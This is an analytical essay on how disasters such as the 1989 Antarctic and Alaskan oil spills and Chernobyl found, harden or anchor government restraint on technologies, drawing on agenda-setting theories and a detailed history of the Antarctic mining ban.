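# Disasters and shock events as founders and anchors of lasting technology restraint

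## What a focusing event is and how it can lead to restraint

Governments sometimes decide against a technology they could develop or use. Several European countries have shut their nuclear power stations or passed laws to shut them, the states that manage Antarctica have banned mining there, and many countries forbid cloning a human being. Some of these decisions came soon after a sudden shock. Nuclear phase-outs followed the reactor accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, the Antarctic mining ban followed two oil spills in 1989, and the cloning bans followed the announcement in 1997 that Dolly the sheep had been born. But a ban that follows a shock may have been on its way already, and a great many disasters produce no ban, so the timing alone does not show that the shock caused the ban. Political scientists have studied since the 1970s how sudden events change law, and their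 theories help clarify what a shock contributes.

Restraint is a decision to forbid, halt or forgo a technology or activity that someone could otherwise pursue. Safety regulation lets the activity continue but tries to make it less dangerous. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the United States Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The act was safety regulation, however strict, because tankers went on carrying Alaskan oil. A law to close the Alaskan oilfields would have been restraint.

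Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, makes a similar distinction. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, borrows two terms from organisation theory. In single-loop learning, policymakers ask whether their policy instruments work and how to improve them. In double-loop learning, they ask whether the activity should happen at all. Birkland's example is whether to drill for oil in Alaska and ship it south. Restraint requires double-loop learning, but he adds that disasters do not prompt either kind of learning automatically, or even often.

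Some cases are borderline. A moratorium counts as restraint while it lasts. If a technology disappears because nobody can sell it, that does not count, even if an accident helped ruin the market, because no one decided to do without it. Rules so costly that nobody can comply with them are harder to classify, and the lawmakers' intent matters.

### Which events count

The phrase "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people active in American health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He found that statistics alone often fail to get a problem noticed in government. It also needs a push, which might come from a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. One of his symbols was the CAT scanner, an expensive imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.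 He thought such symbols mostly reinforce a worry that people already have.

Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, kept only the disaster and gave it a stricter definition. A potential focusing event meets four criteria:

1. It is sudden and relatively rare.
2. It does harm, or reveals that harm could follow.
3. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", meaning people who share a stake in something without living near each other.
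4. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

DeLeo and colleagues call the 1997 book the gold standard in disaster policy research, though Birkland is one of the four, so the judgement isn't independent. The criteria are still useful. The last one explains much of an event's political force. When officials and industry learn of a problem months before anyone else, they can decide how and when to present it. A sudden disaster takes that choice away from them, and unlike a protest march or a publicity campaign, it can't have been planned by any side. The second criterion includes events that have hurt nobody but point to a future harm, so the birth of a cloned sheep can count as a focusing event, as a reactor accident does.

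Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. He measured how the agenda had changed after each event, usually over the following two years, so his theory explains past cases better than it predicts future ones.

An event can dominate politics without meeting these criteria. The COVID-19 pandemic took up an enormous amount of legislative and press attention, but DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it does not qualify, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, its harm had no geographical limit, and it was prolonged. DeLeo and colleagues also concede that there is no clear line between a sudden event and a rapid build-up of bad figures, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

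By 2019 Birkland wanted researchers to drop Kingdon's wider definition of a focusing event, which includes symbols and personal experiences. He argued that these have no definite time and place, and that people in politics constantly create symbols, whereas a disaster comes from outside politics. The narrower usage is clearer, though a disaster can become a symbol, as discussed later.

### From the shock to the law

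When a focusing event leads to a new law, it does so through a fairly regular series of steps, and each of the main theories explains a different part of the series.

A focusing event first draws attention to a problem that usually already exists and already worries a few experts or interest groups. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, an essay on American opinion about the environment, called the period before the public notices the "pre-problem stage". He thought conditions are usually worse during this stage than by the time the public takes an interest. A dramatic event, or a series of them, then leads to what he called "alarmed discovery", when people become alarmed about the problem and feel a rather euphoric confidence that society can fix it soon. Together, the alarm and the confidence make people willing to consider large measures.

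How much attention an event attracts depends on more than the total harm. Flying is safer than driving, but air crashes attract more attention than road deaths because each one kills many people in one place at once. Events also attract more attention when they happen close together, since a second crash can make the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. In Kingdon's interviews with transport specialists, every mention of air accidents dated from 1979, after an airliner and a small plane had collided over San Diego and, some months later, a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago. Research that DeLeo and colleagues review similarly finds that isolated events tend not to open the way to policy change, and that accumulated experience does more. Images matter too. Birkland thinks the Exxon Valdez spill shocked Americans partly because television could show, almost at once, oil on the animals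 and beaches of a supposed wilderness. The same spill beside an industrial port would have seemed like further damage to a place that was already spoiled.

When an issue attracts wide attention, the specialists who controlled it lose that control. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built their theory of policy change on this step, and Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, gives a textbook account of it. Most of the time, a small circle of officials and interest groups runs a given field, an arrangement Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Institutions limit who may take part, and a shared idea supports the arrangement, such as the idea that nuclear reactors supply cheap and plentiful power. Members of the circle keep outsiders away by presenting the matter as solved, dull, or too technical for anyone else. Governments could hardly function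 without hundreds of such circles working in parallel, because presidents, cabinets and full parliaments can deal with only a few issues at a time.

A shock can push an issue beyond its circle of specialists and up to a higher political level. Groups that the specialists had shut out then find an audience, and they look for committees, courts or other levels of government that might be more sympathetic. The prevailing view of the technology changes with the audience. Moving the issue beyond the specialists probably matters more for restraint than for safety rules, because regulators and companies can tighten a standard among themselves but have little reason to propose abolishing the technology they manage.

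A policy monopoly can also collapse without a disaster. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, and a single joint committee of Congress once controlled American nuclear policy between them. Baumgartner and Jones found that this arrangement had collapsed by 1974, and that several committees and a more sceptical regulator had replaced it. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor's fuel melted, came five years later.

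An alarmed public with access to the decision still needs a proposal to demand. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to deal with. In the policy stream, experts, officials and campaigners develop proposals, often long before anyone important has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, party strengths, interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, making large change possible. A disaster can open a policy window, as can a change of government.

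Someone has to join the streams while the window is open. Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, stresses the time, energy and resources they invest in getting an issue onto the agenda. The entrepreneur, who may be a person or a group, has a proposal ready and attaches it to a problem when a window opens. The standard argument for doing so is that the disaster was a failure of policy, and that it would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the government had adopted the proposal.

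The proposal often has only a loose connection with the disaster. Within weeks of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, a package of changes that made terrorism easier to prosecute. The American right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years, and Birkland treats the act as a model case of entrepreneurship. Existing proposals have an advantage because attention moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. A disaster therefore gives campaigners who have spent years arguing for a ban a chance to get it, but if the only existing drafts are for new inspection rules, those rules are the likely result.

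Politics then allows or blocks the proposal. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes later versions of Kingdon's model that divide the window in two. In the agenda window, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the decision window, party strength, bargaining and veto powers determine whether the proposal becomes law. In one of these versions, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, which other people, skilled at building coalitions, must then turn into a measure.

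In the American response to school shootings, most of what came through the first window did not get through the second. After the massacre at Columbine High School in 1999, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and thin school budgets. Congress enacted harsher punishment for shooters and provided money for school security. It had little power over how schools are run and less over the content of films and games, and Birkland thinks the gun lobby had ruled out effective gun control. Defenders of the status quo have the easier task in such fights, because they can call quick action hasty or accuse reformers of exploiting a tragedy, and then wait.

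Groups adjust their tactics to the event. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after a disaster some groups try to widen the argument while others try to contain it, and that the pattern varies with the kind of disaster and the mix of groups involved. After Exxon Valdez, environmental groups came to congressional hearings more often than before and named the spill, while oil companies came less often and preferred to talk about oil spills in general. The nuclear industry was more willing to speak publicly after Three Mile Island. The accident had done no visible damage and by all accounts had killed nobody, so the industry could argue that its layers of back-up systems had worked. The outcomes differed accordingly. In his 1997 book, Birkland credits outrage over Exxon Valdez with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation, but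 finds less concrete results from Three Mile Island, where opinion was already firmly divided.

Finally, attention fades. In the third stage of Downs's cycle, people learn how much a real solution would cost and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them, as smog comes largely from cars that millions of Americans enjoy driving. Some people then get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, until a newer issue replaces it. The old issue then gets little attention for a long time, though interest occasionally revives. It does not quite return to where it started, because the agencies and programmes that governments set up when concern was highest "almost always persist".

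Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in records of the American federal government, where they counted 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of organisations between 1933 and 1982. In most policy areas, activity rose to a peak and then fell. But in the five areas where they could compare the decades before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. This suggests that a burst of concern has lasting effects, although federal agencies are only a rough indicator of policy and creating an agency is not the same as banning a technology.

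Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs did not make clear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters a great deal for restraint. A ban passed during the alarm stays in force by default, and anyone who wants to remove it must find a majority and an opportunity to do so. If the costs become plain while a ban is still under debate, its supporters have to persuade people who already know what those costs are.

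### Birkland's second thoughts

The account so far draws heavily on Birkland's earlier work, but he revised part of that work in a 2019 paper. He used to think of a focusing event as a source of information. In this view, investigators find the causes of a disaster, and policymakers learn what to change. He now calls this picture rather mechanistic and "at best incomplete".

The response to the attacks of September 2001 shows that a disaster does not necessarily clarify what needs to be fixed. The hijackers had carried small weapons past airport checkpoints and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress dealt with both problems, but the debate on aviation security spread to nearly everything that aviation specialists had ever worried about, including bomb detectors and controls on airport staff. Few of the ideas were new. Congress also did not wait to learn from the attacks before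 legislating, and it passed the Patriot Act and created a new government department well before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004.

A focusing event can create the conditions in which a deadlock breaks, as with the oil-spill law, or speed up a trend already under way, but it does not make policy by itself. Kingdon similarly wrote that focusing events need to be accompanied by ideas already in circulation. Birkland expects the range of proposals to widen just after a disaster and then shrink, as people realise that some are unconstitutional and others have no hope of a majority.

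His other change concerns meaning. He argues that a large event starts as something with a date and a place and becomes a symbol that each side interprets to suit its aims. Exxon Valdez could stand for lax regulation of tankers, one crew's inattention on one night, or a nation's insatiable appetite for petroleum. Only the last reading suggests giving something up. For a disaster to lead to restraint, then, somebody has to win the argument that the technology itself was at fault, against people who blame the operator or, as the nuclear industry did in 1979, praise the safety systems. Some vagueness in the symbol may even help, since people who disagree about the cause can still vote for the same law. Full clarity might only make defenders of the status quo resist harder.

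Birkland's paper is a conference draft that ends with hypotheses for others to test, so its claims are tentative. Its three main cases (the 2001 attacks, the school shootings and Three Mile Island) are all American and come from his own earlier research, and none ended in a ban on a technology. He acknowledges that scholars tend to study disaster-prone fields, which biases the sample towards fields where events matter. Kingdon's model has been applied more widely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles between 2014 and 2022 that apply it, covering sixty-six countries. They also report a long-standing criticism that researchers who use the model don't define and measure its terms consistently. These theories are useful for deciding where to look after a disaster, but not for predicting that a ban will follow.

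### Three roles, and a test for telling them apart

If disasters mostly break deadlocks and speed up trends, asking only whether a disaster caused a ban is too crude, because a shock can affect a restraint in three ways. It founds a restraint that would probably not exist without it. It hardens a restraint that already exists or is close to adoption by making it stricter, wider or more binding. It anchors a restraint when the memory of the shock later makes the restraint hard to repeal. One event can play different roles in different countries, and it can found or harden a restraint in one decade and anchor it in the next.

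To tell whether an event founded a restraint or hardened an existing one, we can check what the law already prohibited, and what was scheduled for adoption, the day before the event. If the restraint was already in force or had a firm adoption date, the event did not create it. The same check also undermines some popular accounts of a technology's decline. Baumgartner and Jones judged the civilian nuclear option in the United States "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974. If they are right, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can at most have hastened the decline in nuclear construction that many people believe it caused.

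The next evidence to consider is whether somebody had already drafted a proposal before the shock, though a draft can point either way. A bill that was moving steadily through parliament suggests that the restraint was coming anyway, whereas one that had sat in committee for years suggests that it lacked something the shock supplied. The American oil-spill law is an example of the second kind, although it concerned safety and not restraint. After fourteen years of failure, it is hard to believe that Congress would have passed it in 1990 without the spill.

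The remaining evidence comes from comparing places with a similar industry and similar politics. If countries that the shock barely touched adopted the same restraint at about the same time, a wider trend probably caused it. This is the weakest part of the test, because news crosses borders and an accident abroad can lead to a ban at home, so few countries are unaffected. The comparison is more useful when several countries watched the same disaster and responded differently, because the difference must then come from what each had ready or from its politics.

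Testing whether an event anchors a restraint requires the same three checks, applied to the later date when somebody tries to lift the restraint: what the law said the day before that attempt, who had a repeal ready, and whether similar restraints elsewhere survived without a disaster to remember. These checks can't give certainty, because nobody can rerun history without the event.

Suppose that an invented country, Norland, licenses salmon farms in open cages along its coast. On 3 May a storm wrecks the cages, and 300,000 farmed fish escape into rivers where wild salmon spawn. By December parliament has banned open cages altogether. Before the storm, the upper house had already passed a bill to stop new licences, and the lower house, where the bill had a safe majority, was due to vote on it in June. An anglers' association had also drafted a total ban four years earlier, but no committee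 would take it up. Neighbouring Sudland had the same kind of farms but no bill of any sort. Its public watched the same footage, and its government ordered stronger nets.

The stop on new licences would probably have come without the storm, which extended it to existing farms. If there had been no bill and no June vote, only the anglers' forgotten draft, the storm would have founded the December ban. Nine years later, a new government in Norland proposes to bring the cages back but gives up when opponents replay the old footage, which looks like anchoring. The footage may have mattered less than it seemed, though, if a third country banned cages without any escape and has kept its ban just as easily. Norland's ban may instead have lasted because, after nine years, nobody there still owned a salmon farm.

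## How two oil spills in 1989 helped turn an Antarctic mining treaty into a mining ban

In June 1988 the states that manage Antarctica adopted a treaty that would have let companies mine there under strict conditions. In October 1991 they signed another that bans mining. In 1989, between the two treaties, one ship ran aground beside an American research station in Antarctica and another ran aground in Alaska, and campaigners cited both spills against the mining treaty. But ministers in Australia, the first country to reject that treaty, had been arguing over it for months before either accident, largely about money and territory. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the spills started the move towards a ban.

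### What the mining treaty would have allowed

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze those claims so that scientists could work there in peace, but it did not deal properly with minerals because few people expected mining there to be profitable. Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, traces the change in expectations to 1973, when the drilling ship Glomar Challenger found ethane and methane in the Ross Sea, the first major evidence that Antarctica might hold petroleum worth extracting. In 1977 the treaty's voting members, called consultative parties, agreed on a moratorium on mineral exploration and extraction until they had settled on rules.

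Talks on rules for Antarctic mining opened in Wellington in June 1982. Over twelve sessions, the parties worked from a series of drafts by the chair, New Zealand diplomat Christopher Beeby. On 2 June 1988 they adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA).

Under CRAMRA, the continent would stay closed to miners unless a commission of member states agreed by consensus to open a particular area for exploration. A ten-member regulatory committee, which had to include any state claiming the area, would then accept or reject mining there and monitor whatever it approved. The convention divided mining into prospecting, exploration and development, and each stage had to meet a higher environmental standard than the one before.

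Article 4, reproduced in Blay's *New Trends in the Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (1992), set the main environmental conditions. No mining could begin until the members had judged, on adequate information, that it would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or climate. They also had to be satisfied that the technology for safe operation and "the capacity to respond effectively to accidents" existed. A company that damaged the environment would be liable even if it was not at fault, except in cases such as natural disaster or war. The parties left the details of liability to a later agreement.

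CRAMRA regulated the safety of an industry that did not yet exist. Jackson (2023) points out in a thesis that nobody knew of any mineral in Antarctica worth mining, and that the parties had agreed the rules in case somebody found one. Supporters saw CRAMRA as a precaution. One supporter, John Heap, the British Foreign Office's leading official on polar affairs, was convinced that its environmental conditions were stricter than those of the treaty that replaced it (Dodds, 2021, *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary*). Opponents objected to what Rothwell describes as the negotiators' assumption that mining would eventually take place.

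CRAMRA could enter into force only if sixteen of the twenty consultative parties joined, including eleven developed and five developing countries, and if its institutions could work in every part of Antarctica. Each area's regulatory committee had to include the state that claimed the area, so each of the seven claimants had in effect a veto. Some lawyers argued that a determined group might still bring the convention into force without Australia, France and New Zealand. Rothwell thought such an attempt would test international law, but nobody made one.

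An opponent of mining could therefore stop CRAMRA by winning over just one of seven governments. A ban was much harder to get because the consultative parties make new agreements by consensus, which meant any one of them could block it.

### From the first grounding to the Madrid Protocol

CRAMRA opened for signature on 25 November 1988. Nine states signed that day and the United States signed five days later, but Australia and France did not.

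On 28 January 1989 the Bahía Paraíso, an Argentine supply ship with tourists aboard, ran aground about three kilometres from Palmer Station, an American research base off the Antarctic Peninsula. The ship was carrying 810 tonnes of diesel and spilled about 510, according to Cedre's *Bahia Paraiso*, an account by a French centre that studies water pollution. Nobody was hurt. An American team brought in 52 tonnes of equipment for the survey and clean-up. The oil disrupted research at the station, and a year and a half later scientists were still observing a drop in penguin, cormorant and other seabird numbers.

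A month later, newspapers reported that a Peruvian research ship was leaking oil in Antarctica. Countries kept signing CRAMRA despite these accidents. By mid-April, Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom had also signed, bringing the total to thirteen. Argentina signed even though the ship off Palmer Station was Argentine.

The Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 38 million litres of crude oil. In the following weeks, politicians in France and Australia turned against CRAMRA. On 20 April the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, voiced concern about the convention, and the Australian press reported that France wanted new negotiations. By the end of the month the Australian opposition leader, John Howard, had come out against Antarctic mining. In the first days of May the Treasurer, Paul Keating, publicly backed a "world park" in Antarctica. On 22 May the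 Australian Cabinet decided against CRAMRA, and the prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign it and would seek a mining ban instead.

Jackson writes that the decision stunned Antarctic diplomats. According to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*, New Zealand was appalled because it had started the talks and now lost a diplomatic victory. The United States warned that it would no longer feel bound by the moratorium if CRAMRA failed. Refusing to sign therefore risked allowing mining without any rules.

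Hawke toured foreign capitals in June to promote the ban, but only the French government fully supported him. Even France took until August to commit to a joint campaign. When the consultative parties met in Paris that October, they left both the ban and the mining convention possible by calling one special meeting on environmental protection and another on CRAMRA's unfinished liability rules. In February 1990 New Zealand set aside ratification of CRAMRA, which its own diplomat had drafted.

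Formal talks on a replacement began in Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990. They produced the outline of a protocol, but the parties still disagreed about whether they could review its mining ban later, and some had not given up on CRAMRA. Japan then dropped its support for the convention. Britain followed in the spring of 1991, after John Major had replaced Margaret Thatcher, one of CRAMRA's firmest supporters. The United States held out in June over the terms for reviewing the ban, until President George Bush accepted a compromise in early July. The parties adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, known as the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991. It came into force on 14 January 1998, once all twenty-six states that were consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it.

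### What the Madrid Protocol bans

Article 7 is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban has no expiry date. The Australian Antarctic Program, the government body that runs Australia's work on the continent, calls the idea of a "50-year ban" a common misconception. The mistake comes from the rules for reviewing the Protocol, which change in 2048, fifty years after it came into force.

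Until 2048, the consultative parties can lift the ban only if they all agree. After that, any one of them may call a review conference, which can adopt a change by a majority that includes three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change takes effect only when three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including all twenty-six from 1991, so each of those states keeps a veto. The need for near-universal consent, which worked against the mining rules that most parties wanted in 1989, has protected the ban since 1998.

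The parties also cannot lift the ban unless a legal regime for controlling mining is in force, and Dodds observes that they would almost certainly have to return to something like CRAMRA.

The Protocol's list of harms that all activities in Antarctica must avoid closely follows Article 4 of CRAMRA. The list includes significant effects on air and water quality, further danger to threatened species, and damage to areas of scientific or wilderness value. Blay finds it ironic that a mining ban has its origins in a convention that permitted mining. The earlier work on CRAMRA may help explain why the parties negotiated the Protocol in just under a year.

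### Which objections came before the spills

The proposal for a ban was much older than the spills. In 1972 a world conference on national parks, meeting in the United States, recommended that Antarctica become the first world park. New Zealand took the idea to the consultative parties in 1975 and won support from Chile, but the parties never put it on their formal agenda. In 1978 James Barnes, an American environmental lawyer, founded the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC) to unite groups that opposed mining. *World Park Antarctica*, ASOC's own history of the campaign, describes how he obtained a secret draft of the mining rules and circulated it. Greenpeace set up a base on the continent in 1987 and publicised how nearby research stations disposed of their waste. ASOC and the foundation of the French oceanographer Jacques Cousteau collected 1.5 million signatures against mining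 in less than a year.

These groups were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, with a proposal ready and years of practice arguing for it. But until 1989 they were losing. The consultative parties heard their objections and adopted CRAMRA anyway, after making some concessions on liability.

The early objections within the Australian government were mostly economic. By March 1988, before the parties had adopted the text, the Treasury was objecting over revenue and subsidies. In September Keating wrote to the foreign minister that Australia should not sign, because it would "concede our economic claims over Antarctica for virtually nothing". He also feared that foreign governments would subsidise Antarctic mines that competed with Australian ones. The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Oil Spill Adds Fresh Fuel to Anti-Mining Campaign*, published eleven days after the Bahía Paraíso grounding,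 printed part of this letter and described the Hawke government as split. The newspaper also attributed environmental objections to Keating, though the passage it quoted contains none.

Australian mining companies did not want CRAMRA to succeed either. Dodds reports that industry bodies such as the Australian Mining Industry Council wanted to resist any convention that placed strict rules on future mining anywhere in the world. The council wrote to the foreign minister about CRAMRA on 8 March 1989, between the two spills. The industry thus gave its own government another reason to reject the treaty. In his endorsement of Jackson's *Who Saved Antarctica?*, the treaty lawyer William Bush attributes the outcome partly to "a mining industry out to protect its patch", whose interests happened to coincide with those of environmentalists.

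France changed its position later and more sharply. In February 1989 The Christian Science Monitor still listed it among the pro-mining nations that might press Australia to sign. Ten weeks later Rocard was questioning the convention. Keating had told Rocard about his own doubts when they met in the autumn of 1988, but Dodds gives more weight to Cousteau, a national celebrity and fierce critic of CRAMRA who was widely thought to have influenced the French government. Rocard's public doubts meant that Australia would not have to face Britain, the United States and New Zealand alone if it refused to sign.

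Electoral politics also played a part, though the most often cited example came late. Green independents won seats in the Tasmanian state parliament in May 1989, and Dodds says that Hawke noticed. Howard had already come out against Antarctic mining by then, so the Tasmanian result can only have strengthened an existing competition for green votes. Rothwell reported in 1990 that some governments suspected Australia and France of reacting to their green parties rather than to any real concern for Antarctica. He thought New Zealand's change of mind partly answered this suspicion, since New Zealand had more invested in CRAMRA than any other country.

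The order of events was as follows:

| Objection or pressure | On record by | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a world park | 1972 | Before both spills |
| Australian Treasury's concern over revenue and subsidies | March 1988 | Before both spills |
| Keating's objection over sovereignty | September 1988 | Before both spills |
| Australian Mining Industry Council's letter | 8 March 1989 | Between the spills |
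| Rocard's public doubts | 20 April 1989 | After both spills |
| Australian opposition leader's stand against mining | 29 April 1989 | After both spills |
| Green gains in Tasmania | May 1989 | After both spills |

Before the spills, Australia had reasons to reject CRAMRA and campaigners had a plan for a mining ban, but no government was yet publicly asking for one.

### Why shipping accidents counted against mining

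Both spills were shipping accidents, not mining or drilling accidents. The Bahía Paraíso was carrying fuel and tourists. The Exxon Valdez was more relevant to the debate over mining because its cargo came from Alaskan oilfields.

In February 1989, Catherine Wallace, who represented ASOC in New Zealand, told The Christian Science Monitor that prospecting and exploration would bring more supply ships, then drilling ships, and eventually tankers and pipelines, all in waters with a long record of wrecks. The Bahía Paraíso had run aground in midsummer, in the mildest and busiest part of Antarctica, and help had still taken nearly a week to arrive. Wallace argued that an accident in winter on a more remote coast would be far worse.

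About six weeks later, the Exxon Valdez spill provided the large example this argument had lacked. It happened in cold water, in a rich country with an established oil industry, and even there most of the oil was not recovered. That May, ASOC circulated a paper on the lessons of Alaska for Antarctica at the consultative parties' preparatory meeting in Paris. In June, after three more spills off the American coast within about two days, Wallace made the same argument again. The Press' *Oil spills spark anger over the Ice* (1989), a New Zealand newspaper report, quotes her as saying that under the most optimistic forecasts only 5 to 10 per cent of the Alaskan oil would be cleaned up. She claimed that West Germany, Italy, Belgium, India and Brazil were reconsidering CRAMRA.

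Beeby, by contrast, saw the Bahía Paraíso spill as a reason to sign CRAMRA. He said that if the ship had been working for a mining project under the treaty, it would have had to follow specific environmental controls, perhaps on a different route, and its operator would have been liable for the clean-up.

He had a point about the first spill. A mining ban does nothing about the ships that supply research stations or carry tourists, and these have continued to have accidents, with at least two dozen incidents between 2006 and 2013, including one involving the cruise ship Explorer in 2007. The Protocol does require contingency plans and restrict the discharge of oil, but the parties have been slowest to settle who must pay for an environmental emergency, the question that the Bahía Paraíso raised most directly. They did not agree on rules for this until 2005. When Dodds wrote in 2021, the rules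 were still not in force, and eleven of the parties whose approval was needed had not ratified them.

But the Alaskan spill weakened Beeby's case in a way that better shipping rules could not fix. Article 4 of CRAMRA forbade mining until somebody could respond effectively to accidents, and after Alaska it was hard to believe that anyone could do so in Antarctica. Members who applied the article honestly would approve no oil drilling for the foreseeable future, so CRAMRA would offer little that a ban did not, and applying it loosely would justify the campaigners' fears. A government with other doubts about the convention now had a respectable public reason to reject it.

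The inference also met little resistance because Antarctica had no mines to close, no miners to lay off and no known deposits that would lose value under a ban. In Alaska, which had producing oilfields, the Exxon Valdez spill led to rules for tankers but not to limits on drilling.

### Whether the spills founded the ban

Historians disagree about the main cause of the change. Jackson, an Australian official who attended the negotiations, draws on cabinet papers, diplomatic cables and his own notes to conclude that no single person or event brought it about. He treats the accidents as coincidences that amplified a political argument already in progress. Darby (2023), a thesis by a journalist who had covered the dispute for a Melbourne newspaper, argues that CRAMRA was defeated mainly by forces outside government. *The politics of the Antarctic*, a thesis in international relations, looks further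 back, to a widening gap between the values of a treaty system built around sovereignty and public demands for environmental protection. None of these explanations rests mainly on the spills, but all are compatible with the spills having affected the timing.

The checks for whether a shock founded a restraint or hardened an existing one give mixed results here. On 27 January 1989, the day before the first grounding, the rule in force was a voluntary, temporary moratorium. The only pending replacement was a treaty to permit mining. The proposal for a world park had made no progress with governments in seventeen years. These facts are consistent with a ban that needed a shock.

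However, CRAMRA was in serious trouble before either spill. It could not work without Australia, and Keating, the second most powerful man in the Australian government, had already written that Australia should not sign. He might still have lost the argument in Cabinet. The environment minister, Graham Richardson, disliked mining but had accepted his department's advice to support the convention, and officials were still preparing the case for CRAMRA on 12 April, nearly three weeks after the Exxon Valdez spill. So that spill did not settle the matter on its own. The clearest changes after 12 April were Rocard's statement and the Australian opposition's change of position, though the spill probably made both easier.

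The countries' positions also suggest that the spills alone do not explain the ban. The United States suffered both accidents, one beside its research station and one on its own coast, yet it was among the last to accept the ban. Britain signed CRAMRA after the Bahía Paraíso ran aground and defended it for two more years. Australia and France led the campaign for the ban, although neither spill affected them. They differed from the other countries in that each held a veto and had a government under pressure from environmentalists at home. In Australia, the convention also had opponents in the Treasury and the mining industry.

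The spills mattered even less in the later stage. Once Australia and France had refused to join, CRAMRA could not come into force in any workable form. The remaining parties had to choose between a new agreement and a lasting split in a system that runs on consensus. Dodds thinks Britain signed the Protocol as much to restore that consensus as to save Antarctica. Public pressure also made CRAMRA harder to defend, but by 1991 that pressure had been building for two years and did not depend on a wreck being in the news.

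The spills probably tipped a decision that was already close. The Exxon Valdez probably mattered more, since the first grounding had led to protests but no public change of position by a government. Without either spill, Australia might well have refused to sign, or delayed until the convention lapsed. It is less certain that it would have demanded a permanent ban, because better terms on royalties and subsidies could have met much of the Treasury's complaint but could not have removed the fear of an oil spill. In that sense, the shocks strengthened an existing restraint more than they created one, by helping to turn a temporary moratorium into a binding ban. This made a large practical difference, because if CRAMRA had merely stalled, the only protection left would have been the 1977 moratorium, which the United States was already threatening to ignore.

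## How Chernobyl slowed or stopped nuclear construction

Antarctica had no mines to close in 1989, so a mining ban there disrupted very little. Nuclear power was harder to give up. The world had 363 working reactors in 1985, and Sweden and France got about half or more of their electricity from them. A government that closed its reactors had to replace the electricity they produced.

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were running a test on reactor 4 when its power surged out of control. Explosions blew the reactor open, and a fire spread radioactive material for about ten days. According to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013), the reactor had serious design flaws and the operators had broken several safety rules. Soviet authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and later resettled another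 200,000. About 70 per cent of the fallout landed in Belarus, but wind and rain carried some to Scandinavia, the Alps and the hills of Wales and Scotland. The Soviet government admitted the accident only on 28 April, after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Governments and the public outside the Soviet Union therefore learned of it at almost the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

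In Italy, the accident led to a referendum and the closure of the country's reactors. Most other countries with nuclear power passed no ban, but builders there started fewer reactors or took longer to finish them.

### Italy's referendums of November 1987

On 8 and 9 November 1987, Italians voted in five national referendums, three of them on nuclear power. An ordinary referendum in Italy can only repeal law, so the questions were narrow. One would abolish the government's power to choose a site for a nuclear station when local authorities failed to agree on one. Another would end payments to municipalities that accepted nuclear or coal-fired stations, and the third would stop ENEL, the state electricity company, from taking part in nuclear projects abroad. Each proposal won between about 72 and 81 per cent of valid votes.

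None of the referendum questions was about closing a reactor, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general. It abandoned a nuclear station under construction at Montalto di Castro, and by 1990 it had closed the last working reactors. Csereklyei writes that the vote shut all four Italian stations, but one of them, Garigliano, had stopped producing electricity in 1978.

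The small Radical Party, which relied heavily on referendums, had promoted the vote along with Greens and left-wing groups. It had tried to force a referendum on nuclear power before the accident, but the Constitutional Court rejected the attempt in 1981. The party's proposal, like the one for an Antarctic world park, had been making no progress.

Chernobyl probably founded Italy's restraint on nuclear power. The day before the accident, Italy had operating reactors and another station under construction, and it was not close to adopting a ban. It also had less to lose from a ban than its neighbours did, because only three of its stations still worked.

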